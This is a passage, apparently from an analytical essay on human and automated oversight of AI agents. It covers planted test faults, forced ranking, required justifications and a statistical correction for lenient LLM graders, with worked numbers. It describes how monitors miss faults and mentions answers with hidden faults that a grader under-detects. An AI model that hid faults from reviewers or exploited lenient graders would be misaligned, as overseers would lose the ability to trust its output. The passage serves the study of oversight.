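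Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Many countries require airport scanners to project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, though detailed performance data are classified. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

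Planted items measure reviewers' performance even where they don't improve it. The measurement's accuracy depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. If the planted faults are cruder, reviewers will look more reliable than they are.

### Forced choices and required reasons

Forcing reviewers to rank items prevents them from approving everything equally, which is also the aim of Harvard's cap on A's. In visual search, ranking eliminated the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it.

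But when a trial had no target, people still had to pick something. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people judged whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. Ranking can therefore point an overseer to the most suspicious tenth of an agent's actions, but someone still has to decide whether those actions are acceptable, and that decision is open to the same bias.

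There is less evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons. The two studies of justification that Jawahar and Williams cite concern leniency in staff appraisals, where a manager may know about poor work and choose not to record it. A reviewer who hasn't noticed a fault can't report it, however candid they are. Private ratings drew franker answers from marketplace employers, but they wouldn't help with unnoticed faults either. If asking for reasons only slows people down, it may not help much, since forcing searchers to respond more slowly didn't cure the low-prevalence effect.

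If the rule makes reviewers explain only their rejections, approving probably becomes the easier option. Asking them what they checked before approving would at least add work to both decisions. These suggestions follow from reviewers' incentives, and the search experiments didn't test them.

### Correcting a grader against human labels

If developers know how often a grader accepts good work and rejects bad work, they can correct its overall scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this by estimating both rates from a small set of examples that people have labelled. If a is the share of sound work the grader accepts, b is the share of unsound work it rejects and p is its overall approval rate, then

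share of work that is sound = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose a grader approves 96% of sound answers and rejects 25% of unsound ones. If it approves 92% of a new model's answers, only about 81% of that model's answers are sound ((0.92 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75)). The grader's approval rates also understate differences between models. It would approve 88% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and 94% from one that is right 90% of the time.

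The correction is fragile when the grader is very lenient, because it divides by a small number. If the grader rejects 20% of bad work instead of 25%, the estimate falls from 81% to 75%. If it rejects 30%, the estimate rises to 85%. Correcting for a lenient grader therefore requires a larger labelled set than correcting for a strict one, with plenty of bad examples in it.

Jain and colleagues estimated the rates of all 14 graders together with the quality of 14 models' feedback, using human labels for five models as an anchor. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto, 4.8 for a simple majority and 17.6 for a single grader. The first three figures are less impressive than they look, because five of the six labelled models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing 93% for every model would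 have been off by at most 2.4 points for those five, though by 6.5 for the sixth.

This kind of correction fixes an average but can't identify which approved items are bad. It therefore helps someone choosing between two models much more than someone deciding whether to run a particular piece of code.

It also assumes that a grader's two rates stay the same from one model to the next, but training can change them. In the example with hidden faults, a developer who measured the grader on the first model would find that it rejects 46% of bad answers. If the developer applied that figure to the second model, they would estimate that 96% of its answers are sound, when 73% are. To avoid this, developers would have to label fresh answers from each new model.
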